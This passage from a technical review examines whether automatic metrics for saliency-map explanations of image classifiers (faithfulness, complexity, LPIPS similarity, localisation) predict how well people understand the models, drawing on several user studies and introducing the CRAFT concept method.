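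Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, found a similar mismatch between an automatic score and people's performance, but in a recognition task. They showed 62 people photographs of happy and angry faces with only the pixels that a map ranked highest visible, and increased the visible share from 5 to 60 per cent in ten steps. At each step, participants said whether the face was happy or angry, or that they weren't sure. Participants did best with guided backpropagation, followed by LRP and then gradient saliency, and the differences were largest when about 15 per cent of the pixels were visible.

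Biessmann and Refiano then gave the same partly covered photographs to the network, much as in an Insertion test. No method was consistently best for the network, and gradient saliency, the worst for people, sometimes led to the most accurate predictions. But guided backpropagation maps mostly show edges, and the edges of a mouth are enough to recognise a smile, so people could succeed without learning anything about the network. The experiment, which used only ten photographs, shows that a masking score doesn't predict how well people recognise a smile, but leaves open whether it could predict how well they understand the network.

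### Were they too complex?

A map can also be faithful but too complicated for people to use. Colin and colleagues estimated complexity by JPEG file size. They report a strong correlation for huskies and wolves, where the simplest maps were also the most useful. For leaves the result was inconclusive. The fox maps, which helped nobody, were no more complex than the maps for the other tasks.

A developer who checked the file sizes of the fox maps before showing them to anyone would therefore have found nothing unusual.

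Complexity was more useful for choosing a method, but only for huskies and wolves, where smooth blobs had the advantage of matching a large cue as well as being simple. With leaves, Grad-CAM had a Utility of 1.10 and gradient saliency had 1.13, even though gradient saliency's scattered points should compress badly.

This difference is too small to count against simplicity, though. Each group had about 30 people who made 21 predictions apiece, so a leaf score has a standard error of about 0.02, or more if some participants are better at the task than others. A gap of 0.03 between two methods could easily be chance. The leaf experiment doesn't support the idea that simpler maps are more useful, but it could have missed a modest effect.

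Colin and colleagues suggest that the result may be weak because compressed file size does not match the complexity that people perceive, or because complexity is not the main cause of the failure. The first explanation is quite likely, because in the experiment by Chu and colleagues, file size did not significantly predict how complex people found charts and diagrams. A measure of clutter might have done better on the same maps.

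Colin and colleagues give two different accounts of this finding in the published paper. In their list of contributions, they write that perceptual scores, among which they include complexity, appear to predict failure better than faithfulness scores do. In the discussion, they write that the correlation between complexity and Utility is too low to explain the failure. Both statements can be true, because a weak predictor can still be better than one with no relation to the outcome. But the discussion describes the evidence more accurately, because maps failed only for foxes, and the fox maps were not unusually complex. The claim that perceptual scores predict failure therefore depends on perceptual similarity alone.

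### Where to look and what to look for

All attribution maps show where the evidence is in a photograph but not which features of that place matter, and better faithfulness or lower complexity would not change this. For example, a map that marks an animal's ear would look the same whether the classifier was using how pointed the ear is or how broad it is at the base.

If the maps mark snow in some photographs and grass in others, people can easily see the difference for themselves. If they mark the ears of both kit foxes and red foxes, a participant may learn to look at the ears and still not know which ears go with which answer. Colin and colleagues therefore expected maps to be less useful when the parts marked for one class look much like the parts marked for the other.

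They measured this likeness with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a measure of the distance between two images introduced by Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. The software feeds both images into a neural network that has already learned to process photographs. At each position in several of its layers, the network produces a list of activations, one for each visual pattern that the layer responds to. The software scales each list to a length of 1 and compares the lists from the two images:

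$$\text{LPIPS}(a, b) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{p=1}^{N_l} \sum_{k} \big( v_{lk} \, (a_{lpk} - b_{lpk}) \big)^2$$

Here $a_{lpk}$ is the scaled activation of the first image for pattern $k$ at position $p$ of layer $l$, and $b_{lpk}$ is the same for the second image. Layer $l$ has $N_l$ positions, and $v_{lk}$ is the weight of pattern $k$ in that layer. The formula multiplies each difference by its weight, squares the result, averages over positions and sums over patterns and layers. Perceptual similarity is 1 minus this distance.

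For example, a single layer might have one position, two patterns and weights of 1. If one image produces activations of (3, 4) and another produces (6, 8), both scale to (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between the images is 0. If a third image produces activations of (4, 3), they scale to (0.8, 0.6). Its distance from the first image is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$, which gives a similarity of 0.92.

Zhang and colleagues set the weights using human judgements. They took 64-by-64-pixel patches of photographs and distorted each one in two ways, for instance by blurring it or shifting its colours. People then chose the version that looked closer to the original, taking about three seconds per choice. Across six test sets, a person would be expected to agree with other people's choices 73.9 per cent of the time. Three standard networks scored between 67 and 69 per cent before Zhang and colleagues adjusted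 the weights, while older formulas scored about 63 per cent.

LPIPS is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two damaged copies looks more like the original. Colin and colleagues instead used it to compare parts of different photographs that show different animals or plants. LPIPS compares activations position by position, so two pictures of the same ear may get a large distance if the ear is turned or sits in another part of the patch.

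Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly so that people would judge low-level features rather than the meaning of the image. They also point out that similarity depends on what the viewer is comparing, and ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. *CLPIPS* (2026) raises the same problem with LPIPS, which scores all images on a single scale whether the viewer cares about colour, composition or content. For foxes, the explanation depends on one difference, such as the shape of an ear, but LPIPS combines it with differences in fur colour, lighting and pose.

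### How well does similarity predict Utility?

Colin and colleagues report a strong correlation between similarity and Utility across all methods and tasks. The coefficients below are calculated here from their published scores, not taken from their paper. The intervals are rough, because they treat the six methods in each task as a random sample of possible methods:

| Task | Range of Utility | Correlation of similarity with Utility | 95 per cent interval |
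|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.06 to 1.34 | −0.97 | −1.00 to −0.74 |
| Leaves | 1.05 to 1.13 | −0.62 | −0.95 to 0.39 |
| Foxes | 0.90 to 1.00 | −0.31 | −0.90 to 0.67 |
| All 18 points | 0.90 to 1.34 | −0.75 | not calculated |

The correlations are all negative, as the explanation requires, but only the one for huskies and wolves is clear. The leaf correlation drops to about zero when one method, gradient times input, is left out. The fox correlation is hard to interpret because the groups in that task did not differ significantly, so the differences in Utility may be noise.

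The correlation across all 18 points is weaker evidence than it looks because the points aren't independent. The six Utility scores in each task share one baseline group, so if the fox baseline group happened to be unusually good at the task, all six fox scores would be too low. An ordinary confidence interval for the pooled correlation would therefore be too narrow.

The pooled correlation also depends heavily on differences between tasks. Average Utility was 1.17 for huskies and wolves, 1.10 for leaves and 0.95 for foxes. Similarity, with a correlation of −0.75, accounts for about 57 per cent of the variation in Utility, but the task alone accounts for 70 per cent, so it gives a closer estimate of a score than similarity does.

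Even the order of the two successful tasks depends on the scale. On average, maps closed about 32 per cent of the gap between baseline and perfect accuracy for leaves and 28 per cent for huskies and wolves, so by this measure they were slightly more useful for leaves. The fox task comes last on either scale, even though perfect predictions would have given it a Utility of 1.67, the highest maximum of the three tasks.

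The similarity score may also have correlated strongly with Utility for huskies and wolves because it happened to indicate faithfulness, in this case whether a map had found the classifier's real cue. This classifier relies on the background, so a map that marks snow and grass is right, and it gets a low similarity score because snow and grass look different. A map that wrongly marks the animals gets a high score because huskies and wolves look alike.

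With another classifier, the same score could favour the wrong map. Suppose the photographs had the same backgrounds but the classifier relied on the animals' faces. A map that wrongly marked the snow and grass would still get the lower similarity score, and people would learn a false rule from it. The score reflects what the marked regions look like but doesn't measure whether the classifier used them.

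### Is there a level of similarity at which maps stop helping?

Colin and colleagues suggest that above some threshold of similarity, maps might no longer be useful, however faithful or simple they are. Similarity scores on foxes were high, between 0.378 and 0.410. But integrated gradients scored 0.411 on leaves, higher than any method on foxes, and still helped. People who trained with it predicted the classifier's output correctly 83 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the baseline group (p = 0.03).

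No threshold fits both results. Only a threshold below 0.378 would put all the fox maps above it, but then integrated gradients should have failed on leaves, where it succeeded. Only a threshold of at least 0.411 would allow for that success, and none of the fox maps would reach it.

This is one exception, the score is only 0.001 above the highest fox score, and a result with a p-value of 0.03 may be a fluke. A weaker claim is still possible, namely that maps become less likely to help as the marked parts become more alike. But a developer would need something close to a threshold to decide in advance whether heatmaps were worth using, and these data don't provide one.

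The leaf results conflict with the explanation in another way. A map that marks the veins doesn't show what about them matters. If that missing information were the obstacle, maps should have failed here, yet three methods helped significantly. Perhaps the difference between the two kinds of vein is easy to see once someone knows to look at the veins, while the difference between two kinds of fox ear is not. An experimenter could directly test whether people can spot a difference after being told where to look, which LPIPS estimates only indirectly.

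### One failure among three tasks

Colin and colleagues looked for explanations after they knew that maps had failed on the fox task. With only three tasks, it's easy to find an explanation that fits. Even a property unrelated to usefulness would have a one in three chance of being most extreme for foxes in the direction that would explain the failure. If someone tried three independent properties of this kind, the chance that at least one would fit is $1 - (2/3)^3$, or about 70 per cent.

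The fox task also differed from the others in ways unrelated to similarity. The husky classifier was an older network, InceptionV1, trained on photographs chosen to give it a crude bias. The fox classifier was a ResNet-50 with no such built-in bias, and its mistakes may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 photographs. If they don't, even a map that showed exactly what the network used would not have helped.

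Fel's thesis reprints the analysis unchanged but adds the hypothesis that maps may fail because a network's strategy is too far from human reasoning, so that the fault lies in the network and not in the map. Networks with the same accuracy could then differ in how easily people can predict them. As indirect support, Fel compared the maps of 84 networks with maps people made by marking the parts of an image they found important for recognising the object. The more accurate networks tended to agree less with people.

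However, agreement with maps made by people is a sign of plausibility, and the comparison does not show that people can predict the more human-like networks better. The husky classifier is also a counterexample to a simple version of the hypothesis, because it shows that people can easily learn a strategy unlike their own if that strategy is simple. People would not normally identify a wolf by the ground it stands on, yet they learned that strategy quickly when a suitable map showed it.

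Correlations between scores and human responses can also change from one dataset to the next, so pooled figures can mislead. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared seven automatic scores for counterfactuals with people's ratings. In the combined data, only one score correlated significantly with overall rated quality, at 0.31, and the other six had correlations smaller than 0.1. But diversity, which measures how much the suggested alternatives differ from one another, correlated negatively with several ratings on one dataset and positively on another. Participants in this study rated explanations and did not predict the model's output, but pooling can hide the same kind of reversal in prediction studies.

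No later study appears to have repeated the similarity analysis with new participants and new classifiers. It would be fairly easy to test the competing explanations for why maps fail on foxes by switching to a network that uses a simpler rule to tell the same two species apart. The same kinds of map should start to help if the network's strategy is the problem. If the problem is instead that maps show only where to look, they should keep failing until participants also learn what to look for.

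## Do other experiments find the same?

Six methods in three tasks are too few to show whether a pattern is general or specific to these experiments. Other research groups have compared automatic scores with human performance, using different tasks, maps and networks. Several conclude that automatic metrics are a poor guide to what helps people, but they use "metrics" to mean very different scores, and few tested both faithfulness and complexity.

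### Estimating how often a classifier is right

Kares and colleagues tested both, along with robustness and localisation. They recruited information and communication technology graduates online and report results for 166 of them. Each participant worked with one kind of map: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. The classifier was a ResNet-50, and the photographs came from 12 ImageNet classes picked at random.

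For each class, participants looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class the network classified correctly. They also marked which of six more photographs it would get right. The main measure was the gap between the estimated and true percentages. If the network gets 80 per cent of a class right, estimates of 60 and 100 per cent both count as errors of 20 points.

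Knowing a network's rule is not enough to estimate its accuracy. Someone who knows that the husky classifier relies on snow can predict its answer for a given photograph, but would also need to know how many of the wolves stand in snow to say how often it is right. Participants had to judge from three maps whether the network relied on sensible parts of the image, and then estimate its accuracy from that impression.

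| Maps seen | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions for single photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

The Grad-CAM group estimated accuracy significantly better than both other groups. On single photographs, it significantly outperformed only the LIME group. Kares and colleagues had predicted that guided backpropagation would do best, because they thought human perception favoured edges over surfaces. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of trust or satisfaction.

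Kares and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons of Grad-CAM and LIME, whose results differ slightly. Morrison and colleagues found Grad-CAM more helpful in a game, while Khadivpour and colleagues found similar accuracy with both. But Khadivpour and colleagues had only 20 participants, who made five predictions per condition, so they could easily have missed a difference of two or three points.

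Every group in the 2025 experiment had maps, so the experiment can rank the three methods but can't show that any of them helped. The results for single photographs give some reason to doubt that they did. ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the six photographs were a typical sample, a participant who marked every one as correctly classified would have been wrong on about a quarter of them, a much lower error rate than that of any of the three groups.

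### The best scores went to a different method

Kares and colleagues computed seven scores for the maps, including Deletion, Insertion and entropy. Monotonicity, another faithfulness score, restores pixels to the photograph and correlates the network's probability with the values in the map. Average Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the photograph changes slightly. The Energy Pointing Game, a localisation score, is the share of the map's total attribution that falls inside a box people have drawn around the object. The seventh score is the Gini index, which is called Sparseness in Quantus.

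Guided backpropagation had the best average on four of the seven metrics: Deletion, Monotonicity, entropy and the Energy Pointing Game. Kares and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as best on only two, Insertion and Sparseness, although it helped people most.

They suggest that guided backpropagation may therefore be the better choice for regulatory audits and safety-critical uses, where faithfulness matters most, but add that the evidence is inconclusive. The suggestion is risky because guided backpropagation maps barely change when an experimenter randomises the network's weights. A map of an object's edges can still get a good Deletion score, since blacking out the edges makes the object hard for almost any network to recognise.

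### A complexity score read backwards

Kares and colleagues say that a low Sparseness value indicates a concise map, but they computed the score with Quantus, where a higher value means a more concentrated map.

Their own averages show that it was a mistake to read low Sparseness as a sign of a concise map. Grad-CAM had the lowest Sparseness, 0.43, but also the highest entropy, 10.49, which means its maps were the most spread out. Guided backpropagation had the highest Sparseness, 0.81, and the lowest entropy, 9.30. A map that marked about 10,900 pixels equally and left the rest blank would have an entropy of 9.30, while an entropy of 10.49 corresponds to about 36,100 pixels. On a standard photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, these are 22 and 72 per cent of the picture.

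With the direction corrected, guided backpropagation ranks first on five of the seven scores and Grad-CAM on only one. This increases the mismatch with human performance, because the people who made the smallest errors saw the maps that are most spread out according to both complexity scores.

This doesn't show that complicated maps help people, because large smooth blobs count as complex under both scores. Grad-CAM might well have been the simplest of the three by JPEG file size, the measure Colin and colleagues used, so the result doesn't contradict their finding for huskies and wolves.

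Kares and colleagues also tested whether the scores could predict, within each group, which classes people would misjudge. They fitted a separate model of participants' errors for each kind of map and each score. The table shows how many points the error changes when the score rises by 1. A negative number means that people made smaller errors on classes whose maps had higher scores, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05. The direction for Sparseness is taken from Quantus.

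| Score | Better when | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | low | 2.36 | 43.43* | 24.32* |
| Insertion | high | −6.85 | 0.54 | 9.54* |
| Monotonicity | high | −5.53 | 32.37* | −0.86 |
| Sparseness (Gini index) | high | 13.97 | −46.33* | −13.33* |
| Entropy | low | −15.26* | 9.03* | −1.38 |
| Average Sensitivity | low | −305.60* | −1.63 | −95.04* |
| Energy Pointing Game | high | −13.80* | −17.78* | −5.38 |

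The scores have different scales, so the sizes of the numbers can't be compared between rows. When Sparseness is 0.1 higher, the error is about 4.6 points smaller for guided backpropagation and 1.3 points smaller for LIME.

More concentrated maps were thus associated with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, as one would expect if simplicity helps, but Kares and colleagues list both results as counterintuitive. For guided backpropagation, the results for entropy and the Gini index are now consistent. For Grad-CAM, the entropy result is the reverse, with smaller errors on classes whose maps were more spread out. The Gini result is in the same direction but not significant. Perhaps removing stray specks makes a map of fine edges clearer, while a Grad-CAM blob is more informative when it covers the whole object than when it covers a small part.

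Twelve of the 21 associations are significant. Reading Sparseness correctly raises the number of these that have the expected direction from five to seven, a majority. Kares and colleagues conclude that most of the scores are inversely related to understanding and that only Deletion and the Energy Pointing Game behave as expected, but Sparseness does too.

These figures come from the April 2025 version. Baer and colleagues cite a 2026 article in *Computers in Human Behavior*, titled *Are explainable AI (XAI) evaluation strategies aligned?*, which compares subjective, objective and mathematical measures using saliency maps. It is probably the published version of the same study, and anyone relying on the Sparseness results should check their direction there.

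### Twelve classes are twelve data points

The small number of classes is a bigger problem for the associations, however one interprets Sparseness. Each group had about 55 people who each judged 12 classes, giving about 660 estimates. But everyone in a group saw the same maps, so each score took only 12 different values. The statistical models account for some participants being better at the task than others, but not for differences between classes, some of which may be harder to judge for reasons unrelated to the maps.

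This makes it much too easy to get a significant result. With 12 independent points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, but with 660 it only has to exceed about 0.08. If people badly misjudged two or three classes, any score that happened to be unusual for those classes would seem to predict errors. Running 21 tests adds to the risk, because about one would be significant by chance even if the tests were sound.

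Deletion and Insertion show how a property of the photographs could produce such a result. Both scores average the network's probability over a series of altered photographs that starts or ends with the intact one, so both tend to be higher when the network is confident about the intact photograph. In the LIME group, higher values of each score went with larger errors. Kares and colleagues treat the Deletion result as expected and the Insertion result as counterintuitive, but both could arise if people misjudged the classes about which the network was most confident. The Grad-CAM group doesn't show the same pattern, so the network's confidence can't fully explain the results.

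The Energy Pointing Game has a similar weakness. If an object fills most of the photograph, the box around it will contain most of any map. People may also find it easier to judge the network on large, clear objects. The score would then predict small errors without measuring the quality of the map.

The backgrounds behind the maps also confound the comparison between methods. Participants saw Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible photograph, LIME maps over a faint one, and guided backpropagation maps with no background. Kares and colleagues chose these backgrounds to follow common practice, and they put the original photograph directly above each map to reduce the difference. They acknowledge that the background may still partly explain Grad-CAM's advantage, since the other two groups had to match the map to the photograph in their heads.

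### Judging whether a label is correct

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 lay people a task closer to everyday use. Participants saw a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 network had chosen and the network's confidence in that label, then decided whether the label was correct. About half saw ImageNet photographs, and the rest saw photographs of 120 dog breeds.

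Some participants got no further help. Others also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the small region of the image that best preserves the class score. Another group saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. Instead of a heatmap, the last group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class most similar to the one being classified, as measured by activity in the network's last convolutional layer.

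The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. A third of the photographs were ones the network had classified correctly, a third were ordinary photographs it had misclassified, and a third were adversarial, meaning the experimenters had altered them slightly to make the network fail.

| Help provided | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
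| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the training photographs helped most, and significantly more than Grad-CAM or the unrelated heatmaps. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, another colourful bird. The nearest training photographs showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters don't have, so participants could see the mistake. A heatmap would have highlighted the bird whether the label was right or wrong.

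A small test with machine-learning researchers gave a similar result. Six who used training photographs were right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68.0 per cent for five who used Grad-CAM.

On dog breeds, participants who saw training photographs or Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than those who saw only the label and confidence. Lay people often couldn't tell the breed in the training photographs from the similar breed in the photograph they were judging, and adversarial photographs led many of them to accept a wrong label. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial photographs and weighted the ordinary ones by how often each kind occurs in practice, participants who saw training photographs did best, at 82.9 per cent. That was just above the 81.1 per cent that a simple cut-off on the network's confidence achieved without any people.

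The unrelated heatmaps test faithfulness more directly than any correlation, because they contain no information about the classifier. People shown these maps did about as well as people shown Grad-CAM on both sets of photographs. But in the husky experiment, people who trained with unrelated maps did far worse than the Grad-CAM group. They had to predict the classifier's output, whereas someone deciding whether a bird is a lorikeet can judge from the photograph itself.

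### Localisation scores are not faithfulness scores

The study by Nguyen and colleagues is well known for finding that automatic scores correlate poorly with human performance. It used three scores, all of which measured localisation. The Pointing Game checks whether the brightest point of the map lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. Intersection over union divides the area shared by the map's marked region and that box by the total area they cover. Weakly supervised localisation draws a second box around the marked region and counts the map as correct if the intersection over union of the two boxes is above 0.5.

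For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with people's accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. Even the highest, 0.22, accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

A correct map can fall outside the box, as it does for the husky classifier, so none of this is about faithfulness. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compute Deletion or Insertion, so we can't tell from their correlations whether those scores predict human performance.

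The correlations would have been low even if localisation mattered a good deal. The 161 participants each gave 30 counted answers, spread over 450 photographs and five kinds of help, so only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of help. A photograph's accuracy was therefore usually 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and that much noise pulls any correlation towards zero.

The analysis also used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so the right answer was always "yes". A map could do well just by making people more willing to agree. Testing whether well-placed maps help people tell right labels from wrong ones would require including photographs that the network misclassified. Localisation scores are awkward to use on those photographs, because the box surrounds the true object and the map explains a different label.

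The experiment provides little evidence about complexity either. Nguyen and colleagues had planned to include three more attribution methods, gradient saliency, integrated gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot study because their maps were too noisy to be useful. The two remaining methods both produce smooth regions, so the main study could not test whether very noisy maps help people less. The pilot supports the idea that legibility matters, but only through the researchers' judgement about which maps to drop, because they did not measure how accuracy varied with noise.

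### Picking the right prediction from four

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) made it harder for participants to rely on what they already knew. They hid the class names and, in most of the studies, used photographs of 200 bird species, which few lay people can tell apart. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in all.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct. Grad-CAM maps seemed to convince them even when the network was wrong. For birds, people judged 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions to be correct, but also 67.2 per cent of the incorrect ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 per cent.

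In another task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own heatmap, and picked the one they thought was correct. They also picked the one they thought the network had chosen, which is closer to a test of simulatability. Guessing would give 25 per cent on both questions. Kim and colleagues ran this task with Grad-CAM and with BagNet, a network that scores small patches of the image separately:

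| Maps and photographs | Found the correct class (network right / wrong) | Found the network's choice (network right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71% / 26% | 69% / 54% |
| BagNet, birds | 46% / 32% | 50% / 30% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 51% / 30% | 48% / 36% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 38% / 26% | 47% / 34% |

The BagNet results show that a map can be faithful by construction and still be hard to use. BagNet makes a heatmap for each class, adds up its values and predicts the class with the highest total. The maps therefore contain the values the network uses to decide, rather than an approximation made afterwards. Participants only had to find the heatmap with the most red and the least blue, yet on birds they picked the network's choice just half the time when it was right and 30 per cent of the time when it was wrong, probably because the four maps looked too similar.

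Grad-CAM did better on birds, although its maps are less closely connected to the decision. This comparison isn't controlled, because the two kinds of map explained different networks. Participants also saw four maps of one photograph, whereas those in the husky experiment learned from many photographs and then worked without maps.

Kim and colleagues compared the Grad-CAM results with three localisation scores: the Pointing Game, the Energy Pointing Game and intersection over union. The scores had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the predictions, and no meaningful relationship with which of the four maps participants chose. Kim and colleagues say this agrees with Nguyen and colleagues and with the study of foxes, huskies and leaves. It does agree about localisation, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested a faithfulness score.

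Kim and colleagues also tried telling participants the true class of the ImageNet photographs. When the network was right, performance with Grad-CAM fell from 51 to 49 per cent, a drop small enough to be chance, even though knowing the class should have made the correct prediction easier to find. The researchers suggest that people who know an object's name may favour the heatmap that covers it most neatly, which isn't necessarily the map for the correct class.

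### The face experiment, looked at again

Two papers report the experiment with happy and angry faces, in which people did best with guided backpropagation but the network's own results gave no clear ranking. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) describes it in full. Biessmann and Refiano's 2021 paper is a shorter account with the same number of participants, photographs, methods and mask sizes, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

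The automatic score may have failed to rank the methods because the network could barely do the task. According to the longer account, the network classified about 59 per cent of the 114 happy and angry faces correctly. Since 69 of the faces were happy, always answering "happy" would have been right 61 per cent of the time. Hiding pixels from such a network and counting its correct answers reveals little about which pixels it needs. With ten photographs, a single changed answer also moves its accuracy by ten points.

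The human ranking has stronger evidence behind it. Each of the 62 participants gave 300 answers. With 6 to 15 per cent of the pixels visible, almost twice as many were willing to name an emotion with guided backpropagation as with gradient saliency. Each person saw every face with all three methods, so they may have remembered some faces from earlier rounds. The random order spread this advantage across the methods and, if anything, made the methods look more alike than they were.

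Biessmann and Refiano also found that guided backpropagation led people to give the same wrong answer as the network more often, and they warn that intuitive explanations can encourage people to follow a model's mistakes. Chance could also explain this result. Participants saw only the visible pixels and could answer "I don't know", which they did least often with guided backpropagation. People who give an answer more often will also match more of the network's wrong answers by chance.

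### Newer studies rely on ratings

Most 2026 studies that compare metrics with people have measured how people feel about explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined benchmarks for Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among features by averaging each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. Its participants were analysts in a high-stakes setting, and its statistical models adjusted for case difficulty, the size of the prediction error, and the analysts' experience and expertise.

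No standard metric was positively associated with how clear the analysts found an explanation or how confident they felt. Sparser explanations, which concentrate on fewer features, were associated with lower confidence. This may not be a flaw of simpler explanations, because confidence reflects only how well analysts feel they understand. An explanation that makes an analyst less confident when the model is wrong has helped them.

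*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* tested whether a combination of metrics predicts people's responses better than any single metric, using ratings of counterfactual explanations from 167 people. Adding more metrics to the statistical models did not reliably improve their predictions and often made them worse on new explanations. However, each dataset had only 25 or 30 explanations for up to seven metrics, and models fitted to so few cases often fail on new ones. By its own calculation, the study could reliably detect only a combination that explained at least 40 per cent of the variation, so a weaker one might still exist.

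### What holds across the tasks

The table includes the earlier results of Colin and colleagues for comparison. "Expected" means that better scores went with better human responses.

| Study | What people did | Type of score | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | Predicted the classifier's answers | Faithfulness | Weak, slightly negative |
| Colin and colleagues | Predicted the classifier's answers | Complexity (file size) | Expected for huskies and wolves, unclear for leaves |
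| Kares and colleagues | Estimated the classifier's accuracy | Faithfulness | Deletion expected in two groups, Insertion and Monotonicity reversed in one each |
| Kares and colleagues | Estimated the classifier's accuracy | Complexity (Gini index, entropy) | Expected for guided backpropagation and, by Gini index, LIME; reversed for Grad-CAM by entropy |
| Kares and colleagues | Estimated the classifier's accuracy | Localisation | Expected in two groups of three |
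| Nguyen and colleagues | Judged whether labels were correct | Localisation | 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, otherwise near zero |
| Kim and colleagues | Rated or chose predictions | Localisation | Near zero |
| Biessmann and Refiano | Recognised facial expressions | Faithfulness (masking) | No consistent relationship |
| *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* | Rated clarity and confidence | Several, including sparsity | None positive; sparsity reversed for confidence |

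No type of score has a clear association in the expected direction in every study that tested it. The evidence is also more limited than the number of papers suggests. Only the first two studies in the table compared both faithfulness and complexity with performance on a task about the model, and they measured complexity in ways that can rank the same maps in opposite orders. Most of the participants were in the studies by Nguyen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, which tested localisation. Those results are a good reason not to choose maps by how neatly they cover an object, but they don't settle how faithfulness and complexity compare.

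The best method also changes with the task. Guided backpropagation was the best of three methods for recognising a smile from a few pixels, but Grad-CAM was better for estimating a network's accuracy. A heatmap with no connection to the classifier was as good as Grad-CAM for checking labels, but it didn't help people learn to predict the classifier's output. A score that depends only on the map, the model and the photograph is the same for every task, so it can't match the human ranking in all of them.

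Explanations also tend to make people agree with the model. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues accepted more than half of the wrong predictions that came with a Grad-CAM map. Nguyen and colleagues found that people with explanations accepted the network's labels more often, except for those shown the unrelated heatmaps, who rejected them more often. If the model in an experiment is usually right, this tendency alone would make maps look helpful, which is a reason to include many of the model's mistakes.

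## Does it help to show what matters as well as where?

Colin and colleagues argued from their finding about similar-looking regions that heatmaps failed on foxes because they show where a classifier's evidence is in an image but not what that evidence is.

If the claim is right, explanations that show what matters as well as where should help most on foxes and least on huskies and wolves, where the difference between snow and grass is obvious without them. An experiment can test this by adding this information and repeating the prediction task.

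### Splitting the evidence into concepts

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) ran that experiment in *CRAFT*. The four researchers who designed the test in the original study also helped develop the new method. CRAFT divides a network's evidence for a class into visual "concepts" and shows the viewer each one as a set of similar image crops.

The software collects photographs that the network assigns to the same class, rightly or wrongly, and cuts them into crops. It records how strongly each crop activates the units of one layer, which gives a table $A$ with a row for each crop and a column for each unit. It then looks for two smaller tables, $U$ and $W$, whose product comes as close as possible to $A$:

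$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \, \| A - U W^{\top} \|_F^2$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each column of $W$ is a concept, meaning a pattern of activity across the units, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one crop. Suppose "snow" is the pattern (2, 0, 1) and "fur" is (0, 3, 1). A crop with activations (4, 3, 3) then contains two parts snow and one part fur. No entry can be negative, so concepts can't cancel each other out. For the class "chain saw", the concepts seem to be the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

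A concept that people recognise may still have little effect on the network's answer. To estimate the effect, the software multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, passes the result through the rest of the network and records the output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

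Here $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers for all the other concepts. The index is the share of the output's variation that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ varies. If the output were $3a + b$, with $a$ and $b$ the random amounts of two concepts, the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. On 100,000 ImageNet photographs, removing concepts in order of this index lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of TCAV score.

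CRAFT also draws a separate heatmap for each concept, using Grad-CAM to trace the concept back to the pixels. In one example, a network labels a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marks one region, while CRAFT marks two and shows image crops of dirt for one and ski trousers for the other. People often wear ski trousers when they shovel snow, which may explain the mistake.

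If a concept looks like a mixture, the software can repeat the procedure on an earlier layer and split it into sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues tested whether the groups of crops make sense to people by asking 73 volunteers to find the odd one out among five crops, four of which shared a concept. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Machine-learning experts were right 70 per cent of the time for concepts and 75 per cent for sub-concepts, while lay people were right 61 and 67 per cent of the time. The improvement from concepts to sub-concepts was significant only for lay people. People can therefore see that the crops belong together, but this task doesn't require them to know how a concept affects the network's answer.

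### A large gain on huskies and none on foxes

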